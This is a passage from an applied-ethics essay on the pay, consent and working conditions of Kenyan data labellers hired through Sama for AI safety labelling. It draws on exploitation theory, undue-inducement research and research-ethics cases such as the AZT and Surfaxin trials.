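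Several premises also fail in particular cases. A worker Teleperformance hired as a customer service representative did not consent to moderating violent posts (step 3). A labeller who develops a lasting illness may end up worse off than if she had never taken the job (step 2), and her family may suffer too (step 4). An employer cannot rely on the non-worseness claim in these cases. A harder case is a labeller who knew what she would be reading, coped reasonably well and was glad of her $1.44 an hour. If her employer wronged her, the argument must fail at step 1, 5 or 7.

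### Where the argument may go wrong

Doing nothing may be worse than we usually think. Berkey (2020), in *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation*, suggests that employers can have a duty to hire worse-off people instead of better-off ones and to pay them fairly. If so, a lab that avoids criticism by moving its labelling from Nairobi to Ohio may also have done something wrong. Step 1 would then be false, but this view is demanding, because almost every company could hire poorer people than it does.

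Jeremy Snyder rejects step 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Sample both hold that it is disrespectful to profit from people whose basic needs are unmet without making sure that the deal meets those needs. On this view, a client lab would have to set a price that lets the outsourcing firm pay its workers enough to live on. By WageIndicator's figures, most Kenyan data work pays less than that.

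Zwolinski would ask why this duty falls on the employer instead of on every rich person. A reasonable answer is that a full-time employer takes up the worker's time, which other rich people don't. A worker who spends nine hours a day labelling can't spend those hours growing food, studying or looking for a better job, so she depends on that employer to meet her needs.

The same answer shows where Snyder's account is weak. If you buy an apple from a poor woman's stall, you don't owe her a year's living expenses, but it's unclear what you do owe her. Platform work often resembles this purchase. The workers in *Data Work in Egypt* averaged 12.3 hours a week, and someone working for several clients can't expect each of them to cover her rent. An hourly living wage solves part of the problem, but it doesn't help someone who can find only three hours of work.

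Benjamin Ferguson argues that an employer that gains unfairly from a worker exploits her only if it also believes, or ought to believe, that its gains wrong her. He added this condition because unfair deals are so common, and because people often can't tell which side is gaining too much, in which case it makes little sense to blame either.

The condition matters when a client hires workers through an outsourcing firm. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay. But a client that agrees to an hourly price can easily ask how much of it the workers receive, so ignorance is a poor excuse. Every large lab has had reason to ask since Perrigo's investigation in 2023. Ferguson's account would require labs at least to find out what labellers earn.

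Ferguson's later work gives some support to the other side. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* (Ferguson 2025) argues that workers and others in standard cases of exploitation often give morally valid consent. If valid consent makes a deal permissible, many of those cases are not wrong. On this view, it matters more whether labellers knew what they were agreeing to, and less what they were paid.

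Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that one can also coherently accept that low pay is wrong while denying that outsiders should stop it. Zwolinski goes further, saying that even where employers violate workers' rights, those who want to interfere must show that the workers would be better off as a result. He compares an outsider who takes away a sweatshop job to a busybody who stops a robbery victim from handing over his wallet, which the victim has good reason to do even though the robber is in the wrong.

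### One deal or a rule for all

Wenner (2014), in *Against Permitted Exploitation in Developing World Research Agreements*, argues against a principle from Wertheimer's later work. Under this principle, it is wrong to prevent an unfair deal if the weaker party benefits and gives informed consent, and no one else is harmed. Someone who accepts the principle can still condemn the deal, because the principle only covers interference.

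Wenner's main point is that this argument is about one deal at a time, whereas poor communities compete with each other to host trials. If one asks for more, the sponsor goes elsewhere, so each has reason to accept little, even though all would prefer better terms. A minimum wage solves the same problem for workers who would otherwise undercut each other. It restricts what each worker may accept, but it is not paternalistic, because it helps workers get what they already want.

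The Sama figures show how this would work. Suppose firms in Nairobi and Kampala both offer labelling at $12.50 an hour, and a client would pay up to $16. If only the Nairobi firm raises its price to $13.94 to double its labellers' pay, the client moves to Kampala. If both firms have to charge $13.94 to double pay, the client still buys the labels, and workers in both cities earn twice as much.

For research, Wenner suggests using international trade rules, or having American and European regulators refuse to approve drugs unless the host communities received enough benefit. Data work has no comparable regulator, since nobody has to approve a chatbot's training labels before the chatbot goes on sale. But data work has a small number of very large buyers, which drug trials lack. If a handful of client labs adopted the same minimum pay, much of the competition on wages would end without any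 new law.

Her argument does not show that a single lab acts wrongly when it pays the going rate, and she leaves that question aside. A lab that pays more than its rivals bears a cost they avoid, but for safety labelling that cost is probably too small to be much of an excuse for not paying more.

### Fair benefits

Research ethics has its own accounts of what a rich sponsor owes the people it works with. Under an older rule, which CIOMS stressed in 1993, a successful drug should become reasonably available where researchers tested it. Wendler and Shah (2017), in *Fair Benefits and Its Critics*, point out that many trials don't produce a successful drug. Participants then bear the risks and their community gets nothing.

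Conference participants proposed the fair benefits framework in 2002 and set it out more fully in 2004. It focuses on how much people receive rather than on the kind of benefit. It keeps an existing requirement that research address local health needs and adds three conditions. Participants and their community should receive more when they bear greater risks or when others gain more from their contribution. They should have a say in what they receive. A public record of earlier agreements should let communities compare the terms they are offered with earlier ones.

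A client lab that followed this approach would pay more for labelling descriptions of child abuse than for labelling restaurant reviews. It would negotiate with labellers or their representatives, and publish what it pays the outsourcing firm and what the workers receive. Publishing these figures would be a large change. Outsiders know the $12.50 rate only because a journalist obtained the contracts, and confidentiality clauses discourage workers from discussing their terms.

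The requirement to address local needs is harder to apply to data labelling. Kenya might gain from filters that understand Swahili and Sheng, but a filter that works well only in English would do little for most people who live near the labellers. The requirement also seems unnecessary, since few people think a garment factory must make clothes that local people will wear.

Angela Ballantyne objected in 2008 that the framework calls for a fair level of benefits but contains no principle for deciding what level is fair. In practice, this leaves only consent to check, and the framework's supporters agree that people can consent to exploitation. A public record of past deals would not fix this, because one compiled for Kenyan labelling in 2021 might well have shown that $1.44 an hour was normal.

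Ballantyne later proposed her own principle, that in an unjust world the poorer side should receive as much as possible while the sponsor still has reason to take part. A client lab would therefore raise pay until any further increase would make it go elsewhere. On the rough figures above, this could be many times what the Sama labellers earned. The rule is difficult to apply because only the lab knows at what level of pay it would leave, and it has an incentive to understate that figure.

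Wendler and Shah accept that the framework needs more work on what counts as fair, but argue that rival frameworks need at least as much. That may be right for research, but wage negotiators can at least start from published estimates of what a family needs to live on.

### Background injustice and human development

Alex John London thinks the fair benefits framework has the wrong starting point. In *Justice and the Human Development Approach to International Research*, London (2005) criticises what he calls the minimalist view. On this view, a trial is just if it makes nobody worse off than they would have been without it, brings the community some benefit and has the community's agreement.

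His example is a drug trial that Discovery Laboratories proposed in 2001. The company wanted to test Surfaxin, a treatment for newborns who can't breathe properly, in poor Latin American communities. It would modernise their intensive care units, but about 325 dangerously ill babies would receive a placebo instead of the effective treatments available in rich countries. A minimalist can defend this, because the babies would not have received those treatments anyway. After protests, the company redesigned the trial and moved it to the United States, and the Latin American hospitals lost the promised equipment.

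London objects that the defence bases what people are entitled to on their existing situation. The defence leaves out why the hospitals were so poor, who was responsible, and whether the families had a claim to something better. The same objection applies to a lab that defends paying $1.44 an hour by saying that the workers were unemployed before.

London proposes a human development approach, under which research should strengthen the institutions through which a community meets its members' basic needs. A client lab would then owe more than higher wages. The lab could also help build local mental health care for people who do this work, or buy from outsourcing firms that train staff for better jobs. This is a lot to ask of a company that buys four months of labelling for $200,000, but it is more reasonable to ask of companies that have relied on Kenyan workers for years.

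On other accounts, the injustice behind a deal can itself make the deal exploitative. Hillel Steiner holds that an employer exploits a worker if it can pay her so little only because someone earlier unjustly denied her better opportunities. On his view, if her wage is low for an innocent reason, such as a lack of marketable skills, her employer isn't exploiting her, however poor she is. Malmqvist has also argued that exploitation consists in taking advantage of injustice. This offers a reply to the non-worseness claim, because a company that profits from people's unjust poverty does something that a company with no dealings with them does not.

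Landström makes a related argument that sweatshop workers face an "oppressive double bind", in which every option they have helps maintain the system that limits their choices. He concludes that those who benefit from structural injustice have a duty not to put its victims in this position. A labeller faces a similar bind when she must either accept the rate, which confirms to clients that Kenyan labour is cheap, or refuse it and have no income.

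Someone can profit from an injustice without exploiting anyone. The usual example is a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. Wendler and Shah add that correcting a history of injustice one clinical trial at a time would be odd and inefficient. Both points count against the view that client labs have a duty to make up for everything that has made Kenya poor, a task better suited to taxes and aid.

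These objections count much less against a narrower duty not to weaken workers' bargaining position. The industry causes some of that weakness through contracts of a few weeks, confidentiality agreements, and contractor status that leaves people without the right to organise. Zwolinski himself accepts that his argument fails if sweatshops make it harder to form unions in the rest of the economy, because the employer is then making workers' alternatives worse as well as adding a new one. A client lab could meet this duty by refusing to buy from firms that use such terms.

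### Whether higher pay would cost workers their jobs

Applying any of these accounts could harm the workers it is meant to help if higher pay drove the work away. Zwolinski warns that employers facing higher wages may move to a cheaper country, or to a richer one where the same money buys more skilled labour. The Surfaxin case shows that fairer terms can leave a poor community with nothing.

Wenner replies that a sponsor could often pay more and still have a reason to come. One estimate put the cost of developing a tuberculosis treatment at $26.6 million in a rich country and $9.9 million in a poorer one. A sponsor could spend several million dollars more on the host communities and still save money. The gap in labelling looks similar if Kenyan labels cost about half as much as American ones.

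A second worry is that the budget is fixed, so higher pay for some means no job for others. This may be true of a university with a grant. But wages were such a small part of Sama's price that raising them would have left the labellers as a group much better off, even with a fixed budget. At $13.94 an hour, $200,000 would have bought about 14,350 hours instead of 16,000, a fall of 10%, but the labellers' total pay would have risen from about $23,000 to about $41,300. Their total pay would have fallen below the original amount only if OpenAI had responded to the 12% price rise by cutting its order by more than half. In a team of 36, however, three or four people might have lost their jobs, and the others' raises would not have compensated them.

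The best evidence from another industry comes from Indonesia, where activists campaigned in the 1990s against conditions in factories supplying brands such as Nike. The economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse (2010) compared wages and jobs in the targeted factories with those elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. Real wages rose sharply in the targeted factories. Profits and investment fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment.

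Evidence on legal minimum wages in poorer countries is less reassuring. David Neumark and Luis Felipe Munguía Corella (2021) reviewed the research and found mixed results, but studies were more likely to find job losses where the minimum was high enough to affect pay and the government enforced it. This is compatible with the finding on campaigns against famous brands, because those campaigns put pressure on a buyer that can afford to pay more, while a minimum wage also covers small local employers that may not be able to.

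Data work is probably easier to move than sewing. A garment company has to find a new factory, but a platform can end its work in a country overnight, as Remotasks did in Kenya and Nigeria. Google's decision to drop Appen after Appen's workers won a raise may be another example. So a pay rise by one outsourcing firm, or a minimum wage in Kenya alone, carries a real risk that the work will move elsewhere.

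A minimum set by the client lab is safer, because it applies wherever the lab sends the work. Workers can still lose jobs if the lab sets the same dollar amount everywhere. Anthropic's minimum of $16 an hour is more than ten times what a Sama labeller took home. A lab that paid such a rate worldwide would lose much of its financial reason to hire in Nairobi and might prefer American workers. Doubling the labellers' pay would not have had that effect.

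Automation is less of a reason to keep wages low. At $12.50 an hour, a labeller who read 250 passages in a nine-hour shift cost OpenAI 45 cents a passage, and one who read 70, Sama's figure, cost $1.61. The raise would have added about 5 cents to the first amount and 19 cents to the second. A small language model can now classify a passage for well under a cent, so a lab that trusts a model's judgment will already prefer it. Labs that still pay people do so because they need human judgment, and another 5 or 19 cents a passage is unlikely to change that.

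## Whether extra pay for disturbing work distorts consent

Higher pay may answer the charge of exploitation, but it prompts the opposite worry in research ethics, that a payment can be attractive enough to lead people into danger. Under Sama's contracts with OpenAI, agents received a monthly bonus of about $70 for working with explicit material, which added 41% to their basic salary. If a drug company offered poor volunteers 41% more to join the riskier of two trials, an ethics board would probably ask whether the money was clouding their judgment.

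### What makes an inducement undue

An offer is an undue inducement when it meets four conditions: it is highly attractive, it causes someone to judge badly, the bad judgment leads them to accept a serious risk, and harm results or is likely to result. Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* summarises a well-known definition by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, which merges the risk and the harm into a single condition.

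High pay alone does not distort consent. Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, imagine a researcher who offers $1,000 for completing a psychological questionnaire. They call the offer foolish but not unethical, since the participant risks nothing. If someone takes a dangerous job at ordinary pay because nobody mentioned the danger, the problem is deception and has little to do with the amount of pay.

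Undue inducement also differs from coercion. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article about trials that deliberately infect volunteers, applies Alan Wertheimer's test, under which a proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave someone worse off than they would otherwise be and they have no reasonable alternative to complying. A bonus is not coercive under this test, because anyone who turns it down is no worse off than before. A supervisor who threatens to dismiss a labeller for skipping a passage comes much closer to coercion. Exploitation concerns unfair terms, and an exploited person's judgment may be sound. Raising the pay can therefore end exploitation, but it would make an undue inducement worse.

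### Emanuel's argument and the replies

Emanuel thinks that worries about undue inducement in research are mostly misplaced. An ethics board may approve a study only if its risks are reasonable, so a participant in an approved study can't accept an unreasonable risk, even if she judges badly. If a board approves a study that is too dangerous, the board is at fault, and paying participants less would not make the study safer.

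This reassurance doesn't apply to data work, because nobody has to approve a labelling project before it starts. A firm also can't defend the risk by pointing to the number of applicants, since, as Grant and Sugarman note, a risk does not become reasonable just because people will take it for money. But Emanuel's diagnosis still seems right. If reading 250 passages of abuse a day is too dangerous, lowering the quota would protect the labellers, whereas removing the $70 bonus would leave them poorer and just as exposed.

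One reply to Emanuel is that a study can be safe enough for most people and too dangerous for a few. Trials exclude those few, but money gives them a reason to hide whatever would disqualify them. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, cite evidence that some participants conceal their medical history or their part in other trials. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* also mentions psychiatric history, which would matter most for safety labelling. A firm that screened recruits for past trauma would give a war refugee a reason to hide it. But Al and colleagues don't think this justifies limiting payments, because some research suggests that larger payments do not increase deception.

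Al and colleagues do want a limit, for another reason. Suppose a woman distrusts the researchers and strongly prefers to stay out of a trial, but can't bring herself to turn the money down. They argue that she has not joined voluntarily, even if the trial is safe. To separate her case from ordinary reluctance, they use the philosopher John Christman's test of whether she would feel alienated from her decision if she reflected on how she came to make it. Since nobody can observe this directly, they suggest measuring regret and dropout. Until better evidence exists, they would cap incentives at about €100.

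They intend this limit for research, not for jobs. They accept that some people go to the office reluctantly, but they ask more of research because it intervenes in people's bodies or lives and depends on public trust. Their proposed measures would also work poorly in Nairobi, because a labeller with rent to pay may regret every day that they took the job and still never drop out.

Grant and Sugarman's own account fits data work better. They think undue influence corrupts a person's judgment, and that whether money does this depends less on the amount than on what it is for. Incentives become suspect when the person depends on whoever offers them, the risks are high, the task is degrading, or only a large sum will overcome a strong aversion. The worst case is an aversion based on principle. In Relias Media's *When is an inducement 'undue'?*, Neal Dickert gives the example of researchers studying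 blood transfusion who ask Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids it, how much money it would take to get them to participate.

A devout labeller may believe it is wrong to read pornographic stories, and a red-teamer may find it shameful to write racist threats. Extra pay for such tasks could be an undue inducement to act against their beliefs, even if neither worker becomes ill. This concern would not apply to a colleague who finds the same stories merely tedious.

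### What the experiments found

Several researchers have tested whether money changes how people see risk. In 2004 Scott Halpern and colleagues described hypothetical drug trials to 126 patients with high blood pressure. They varied the payment from $100 to $2,000, along with the risk of side effects and the chance of receiving a placebo. Higher payments made patients more willing to take part, but the researchers found no sign that money made patients less sensitive to risk. According to Al and colleagues, the larger payments affected wealthier patients more than poorer ones.

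In *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation* (2021), Halpern, Volpp and colleagues offered real payments to people eligible for two real trials, because hypothetical money is easy to turn down. One trial compared ways to stop smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking. The researchers assigned the payments at random and recorded who agreed to join.

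| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking (654 people) | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital (642 people) | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

If higher payments made people overlook risk, those who thought a trial risky would behave more like those who thought it safe as the payment rose. Halpern and colleagues tested for this effect with an odds ratio that would be above 1 if it existed. They had decided in advance to rule out undue inducement if the whole confidence interval was below 2.0, a limit reported in Physician's Weekly. The intervals' upper bounds were 1.15 and 0.99, so a much stricter limit would have given the same result. Larger payments also did not change how long people spent on the risk sections of the consent form.

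But these trials involved very little risk. An offer of $500 to join a smoking-cessation study could hardly be an undue inducement under Emanuel's definition, even if it affected people's judgment. Commentators quoted in MDedge's *Study finds paying people to participate in clinical trials is not unethical* objected that bioethicists don't agree on what undue inducement is, and that the researchers had tested their own interpretation. Halpern replied that the study had not answered every question about incentives.

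Higher pay may make people more careful. *Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments with Americans. Participants were more willing to join a study that paid more, but they also thought it riskier and spent longer reading about its risks. They apparently took the higher payment as a sign of danger. In Relias Media's *High pay*, Cynthia Cryder recommends telling participants whether the payment reflects the risk, since they will otherwise assume it does.

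This suggests that low pay could mislead applicants for data work. If a job that involves viewing graphic content every day pays the same as one labelling street scenes, an applicant may conclude that the two are equally safe. The December 2025 survey in Kenya found no consistent extra pay for exposure to graphic content.

The most direct test of harm comes from Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*. He offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Most could first choose between a video on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not. Among students given this choice, 88.7% of those offered $30 chose the encouraging video, compared with 81.2% of those offered $3, as the theory of undue inducement predicts. In the same group,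 the higher payment also raised the share of offers accepted from 38% to 71%.

After deciding, the students had to look at, touch and smell the insects, then state the lowest payment they would accept to eat them. A student who had agreed to eat an insect for $30 but now wanted $45 had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of decisions at $3 were mistakes of this kind, compared with just under a tenth at $30. Many students disliked the insects more than they had expected, but $30 was usually enough to make up for it.

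Ambuehl then asked whether anyone could reasonably allow the offer at $3 and forbid it at $30. This depends on how much weight a person gives to the losses of those who choose badly, relative to the gains of those who choose well. Let *g* be the average gain at a given payment, *l* the average loss (as a positive number) and *k* the weight on losses. The offer is acceptable if

g − k × l ≥ 0

In Ambuehl's main estimate, the $30 offer became unacceptable only if losses counted about 11 times as much as gains, while the $3 offer was acceptable only if losses counted less than a quarter as much as gains. No weight on losses meets both conditions, so a cap that allowed the $3 offer but banned the $30 one made no sense. Someone very worried about mistakes should have banned both offers.

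His second experiment was less favourable to high payments. German students could accept between €20 and €80 to take a 50% chance of losing €100. Before deciding, they chose to hear from either a bold computerised adviser, which tended to recommend the gamble, or a cautious one. High payments raised the share who chose the bold adviser from 29.7% to 47.4%. They also distorted judgment by making students too optimistic. Those offered €70 or more put the chance of avoiding the loss at 56.6% on average, when it was 50%. But mistakes increased only slightly, from just under a fifth of decisions, while the gains grew much more. A cap again failed Ambuehl's test, as it did in a version with 348 students where the loss came three months after the payment.

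None of these experiments sampled people as poor as most Kenyan data workers. Ambuehl's participants were students. Halpern and colleagues found that payments did not have a stronger effect on poorer patients, but these were patients in American health systems. *The effectiveness of incentives for research participation*, a systematic review, included only trials from the United States, apart from one from Scotland. The harm in the experiments was also small or brief, whereas a labeller may read abusive material for months. The experiments make it less likely that money generally makes people overlook danger, but they can't show how someone with no other income would respond to an offer of work that could damage their health.

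Poverty could lead people to accept serious risks without distorting their judgment. Someone who can't pay the rent may understand the danger and take the job anyway. She still has a complaint about her lack of alternatives, and perhaps about her wage.

### The bonus for explicit content

Sama's $70 bonus meets some of the conditions for undue inducement better than others. Judging by the labellers' own accounts, the risk was probably serious. It is much less clear that the money was highly attractive or that it impaired anyone's judgment.

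If an agent worked 22 shifts a month, the bonus came to about 4.5 cents a passage at Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, and 1.3 cents at 250, the highest figure the workers gave. Even with the bonus, agents took home less per hour than the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. In research ethics, the standard example of an undue inducement is a sum far beyond what people could otherwise earn.

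The size of the inducement depends on what an agent could have done instead. If she could have worked on a milder project for her basic salary of $170, the inducement was the extra $70. If she would otherwise have been unemployed, it was the whole $240, and capping the bonus would have made her choice almost no freer. The first moderators Sama hired from a poor settlement near its offices seem to have been attracted by the job as a whole. Grace Mutung'u, a digital rights researcher, told Coda Story (2023) that they had described being hired as a dream come true, because the work looked dignified and made use of their schooling. Then, she said, the mental health problems began. These recruits may have misjudged the job badly, but more likely because they didn't know what it would do to them than because of the pay.

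The bonus is easier to understand as compensation for unpleasant and risky work, like the extra pay that divers and night nurses receive. If so, the natural objection is that it was too small. *Payment in challenge studies* argues that research participants should also be paid for risk, and that the fear of undue inducement leads to underpayment. The bioethicist Christine Grady would not allow large payments meant to make up for risk. *Compensation for cures* replies that participants who understand the risks don't need experts to decide how much money is too much. That reply depends on how well people are informed, and data workers are often told very little.

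Al and colleagues distinguish compensation from incentives. People have a claim to compensation because it makes up for their time and burdens, and paying too little can be exploitative. They have no claim to an incentive, which exists only to motivate them. The distinction is useful, but whether a payment counts as compensation should depend on the work, not on the payment's name. Otherwise a firm could escape the charge of exploitation by calling its extra pay for disturbing work an incentive.

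Sama's commission for speed and accuracy is more worrying than the bonus. Grant and Sugarman see no problem with a bonus for completing a harmless study, but if the study is painful or distressing, such a bonus can pressure people to ignore a reasonable wish to stop. Paying for speed creates similar pressure every day, because an agent who pauses after a bad passage, or asks to skip the next one, risks losing money. A fixed monthly supplement is a safer way to pay extra for disturbing work because it doesn't shrink when an agent pauses.

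### Too little or too much

If low pay is exploitation and high pay is undue inducement, it might seem that no wage is acceptable. This apparent dilemma has mostly helped those who want to pay less. *Resuscitating undue inducement* (2008) describes ethics committees that seriously debated whether paying people in a distant country $5 would undermine their agency and $2 would be better. Some investigators in central Africa suspected that the real aim was to save research money. Sama's late founder gave a different reason for not raising pay. According to Coda Story, she said in 2018 that higher wages for workers from poor settlements would "distort local labor markets" and could push up the cost of food and housing.

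Lowering the pay may not make an offer easier to refuse. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, which concerns a trial in Kenya, warns of "ethics dumping", in which researchers run studies in poor places because people there find even low payments highly attractive. Such an offer can be both hard to refuse and unfairly small, and someone who worried only about inducement would cut it further.

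Ballantyne examines this conflict in *Benefits to research subjects in international trials* (2006) and calls it only an "alleged" tension. Most of those who try to resolve it judge the risk separately from the payment. Emanuel would have a board make sure the risk is reasonable, and thinks a high payment is then harmless. Emily Largent and Holly Fernandez Lynch, whom Al and colleagues quote, go further by wanting boards to ask whether payments are high enough. Al and colleagues would allow generous compensation but only small incentives. None of these writers thinks a burdensome task should be badly paid for the participant's own good.

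For data work, it makes sense to limit exposure to disturbing content before setting the pay. The limits would cover quotas, hours and the worst categories of material, and workers could not waive them for more money. The outsourcing firm could then pay well without tempting anyone into an unreasonable risk.

A labeller who earned several times the local wage would still have a strong reason to hide her symptoms to keep the job. Even badly paid workers may do this. A moderator at the outsourcing firm Majorel, whom Coda Story calls Johanna, said she stopped attending individual counselling after her manager raised something she had told her therapist in confidence. (Majorel said its staff highly praised its wellbeing programme.) A right to move to milder work at the same basic pay would reduce the incentive to hide illness without cutting other workers' pay.

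### What recruits knew

There is stronger evidence that workers were poorly informed about the job than that extra pay distorted their judgment. Daniel Motaung, a South African, moved to Nairobi to moderate Facebook posts for Sama. In a 2022 lawsuit against Sama and Meta, he alleged that misleading job advertisements had drawn people from across Africa into the work without disclosing what it involved. This remains an allegation, but it resembles what Tighanimine and colleagues found in the hiring documents. James Oyange, who had expected a customer service job at Majorel, told Coda Story that he raised the difference with his managers early on. He stayed for nine months, until Majorel declined to renew his contract.

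A worker's decision to stay doesn't show that she would have accepted the job if she had known what it involved. By the time she finds out, she may have turned down other offers, signed a lease or moved to another country. An employer who waits until then to disclose the content makes the job harder to refuse.

Secrecy can prevent recruits from getting advice. Kauna Malgwi, a Nigerian who was studying psychology in Nairobi, joined Sama in 2019. She told Coda Story that she had signed a non-disclosure agreement threatening legal consequences if she told anyone that she was reviewing content on Facebook. The agreement confused her, but she needed the money. If she understood the agreement correctly, she could not have told a friend or a doctor exactly what her job was.

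Client labs can reasonably keep unreleased products confidential. OpenAI, for example, didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022, eight months after Sama delivered its last labels. But telling workers that they will read descriptions of sexual abuse so that software can learn to block them reveals very little. Workers need to know the purpose of the work to decide whether they object to it. Someone willing to help filter abusive text may be unwilling to help make a sex chatbot more convincing. Workers who don't know the client's name also can't look up how it has treated others or complain to it when something goes wrong.

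### Moving abroad and refusing tasks

Moving to another country for a job makes the job harder to quit. A former Sama moderator whom Coda Story calls Wabe came from Ethiopia, where he had been imprisoned and tortured, so he felt he could not go back. He said dozens of his colleagues were migrants or refugees in similar circumstances, with too little money and security to speak out or turn down work.

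Under Wertheimer's test, Sama did not coerce Wabe by offering him a job, because it had not created the danger in Ethiopia and the job gave him an income. But a firm does coerce a migrant who depends on her job if it threatens to dismiss her for disobeying, because dismissal would make her worse off and she has no reasonable alternative to obeying if she might have to leave the country. Grant and Sugarman also count dependence among the conditions that make incentives suspect. A bonus for explicit material is therefore more suspect if a firm offers it to migrants already on its staff than if it states the bonus in an advertisement they can ignore.

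OpenAI and Scale AI have both said that workers were free to refuse or stop tasks, but these statements don't show what happened to workers who tried. Wabe said he recognised people he had grown up with while reviewing a video of a massacre in Ethiopia, and asked his supervisor for a five-minute break. She refused, but he left his desk anyway and cried for 20 minutes. Sama told Coda Story that it could not comment on ongoing litigation.

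Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a further lawsuit in which one moderator accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing anyone who did not comply. If that is true, moderators had no real right to refuse. But the allegation concerns moderation for Meta and does not show that Sama treated the OpenAI labellers the same way.

Workers can lose money by refusing disturbing work even if nobody threatens them. An agent who left the OpenAI project for ordinary annotation would have lost the $70 bonus. If the bonus compensates for exposure, it is reasonable to stop paying it to someone who no longer sees the material. But a labeller who skips an occasional passage, or needs a week away from the worst category, should keep it. Otherwise she loses money for protecting herself. Higher basic pay would also help, because the bonus would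 then be a smaller share of a worker's income.

### What valid consent would need

Consent to this work would have to start with an accurate job title and a plain description of the material, including how much of it a worker would see each day. Recruits should also be given the current evidence on psychological harm, including how little anyone knows about the effects on people who only read text. They should receive all this in a language they read easily, before they resign from another job or move.

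Describing the work to applicants is probably not enough for them to predict how they will react to it. Ambuehl's students knew which insects they might have to eat, and most had watched a video or clips about it. Yet the payment they wanted changed by an average of $6.68 after they handled the insects, rising for some species and falling for others. People who have never read abusive text for nine hours are unlikely to predict their reaction any better. An outsourcing firm could show applicants a few representative passages, starting with milder ones, and then let new staff decide again after a paid trial week. A Sama agent earned about $55 a week in salary and bonus, so the trial would cost the firm little.

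A confidentiality agreement would have to let workers discuss the nature of their work with family, doctors, lawyers and union representatives. It could still protect the client's unreleased products and the identities of people in the material.

Consent would also have to be specific and open to change. A worker who agrees to read and label hate speech hasn't thereby agreed to label child abuse or to look at images. Sama says its image pilot for OpenAI changed in this way after it had begun. The firm would need to ask again before each such change and have other paid work ready for anyone who said no.

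## Local or home-country standards of pay and care

A labeller can know exactly what a job involves, agree to it freely and still fall ill. How much pay and care her employer owes her depends partly on whether she is compared with other people in Nairobi or with Americans who do the same work. Medical researchers faced a similar choice in the 1990s dispute over short courses of zidovudine (AZT) for pregnant women with HIV.

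### The AZT trials

The long course of AZT that protected babies in the United States began as early as the 14th week of pregnancy and included intravenous treatment. According to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Ethical Issues in International Research* (2001), poor countries lacked the money and clinics to provide it, and women there did not receive early prenatal care. The new trials therefore tested a lower, oral dose that started later, and compared it with a placebo.

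In 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, criticised 15 trials in Africa and Thailand, nine of which the US government ran or funded. They restated their case in Public Citizen's *Letter Requesting that HHS Halt Plans for Unethical Placebo-Controlled Study of Drug* (2001). Most transmission happens late in pregnancy, and further analysis of the American data also suggested that a short course would work. Doctors therefore needed to know how close the short course came to matching the long one, and had little need to compare it with a placebo. Researchers could compare the two courses while giving every woman AZT.

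*The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (Angell, 1997), an editorial in the journal that published their article, compared the trials with the Tuskegee study. Defenders of that study had also said that the men would probably have gone untreated anyway. Angell argued that researchers owe everyone in a trial the best known treatment, wherever they live. If sponsors owed only the local standard, they could move any research forbidden in their own countries to poor ones.

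She thought a placebo group was arguably defensible in a Ugandan trial of drugs to prevent tuberculosis in people with HIV, because doctors had real doubts about whether the drugs worked. In her view, the fact that Ugandans would otherwise have received nothing was no justification.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the two American agencies that sponsored the AZT trials, replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997) that a placebo group gives definitive answers about safety and effectiveness where the study takes place. Other defenders pointed out that the women would otherwise have received nothing and argued that the long course would remain unaffordable. They argued that a comparison with it would therefore be of little use, whereas governments could supply a cheap course as soon as a trial showed that it worked.

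A placebo trial also needs fewer people, because the difference between a treatment and nothing is usually larger than the difference between two treatments. One placebo trial in Bangkok enrolled 397 women and had results by early 1998. In the placebo group, 18.9% of the infants caught HIV, compared with 9.4% in the group given a short course of AZT. Another Thai trial gave every woman some AZT and compared longer courses with shorter ones. It enrolled 1,437 women and reported in 2000, but it also showed that the shortest course worked much less well than the longest, which the placebo trial could not have shown.

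The defenders were therefore right that placebos saved time, and in an epidemic a two-year delay leads to many deaths. But roughly 19 infants in Bangkok who caught HIV would probably have escaped it if their mothers had received the short course instead of a placebo.

### Surfaxin

Alex John London's example, the Surfaxin trial planned for Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and Mexico, was harder to defend. American regulators had already approved four other surfactants, drugs that help a premature baby's lungs to inflate, and in its European trial Discovery Laboratories planned to give every infant an active drug. Public Citizen estimated the avoidable deaths among the 325 infants due to receive a placebo from the expected death rate (30%), the share of deaths due to the lung condition (half) and the reduction in deaths from surfactants (34%):

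325 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.34 ≈ 17

The AZT researchers had at least been looking for a treatment that poor countries could use. Surfaxin's maker would have earned most of its money in rich countries, since Latin America accounted for only 7% of the world's drug sales. Treating the infants would also have been practical, because they would already have had breathing tubes through which doctors could give a surfactant. At American wholesale prices of $1,079 to $2,440 a course, an approved drug for all 325 infants would have cost between about $350,000 and $800,000. Public Citizen's *Placebo-Controlled Drug Trial in Latin America Redesigned* (2001) reports that the redesign after the protests gave every infant active treatment.

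Safety labelling resembles the Surfaxin plan more than the AZT trials because the client is a company that could afford to do more, and most of the benefit goes to users elsewhere.

### What the research rules require now

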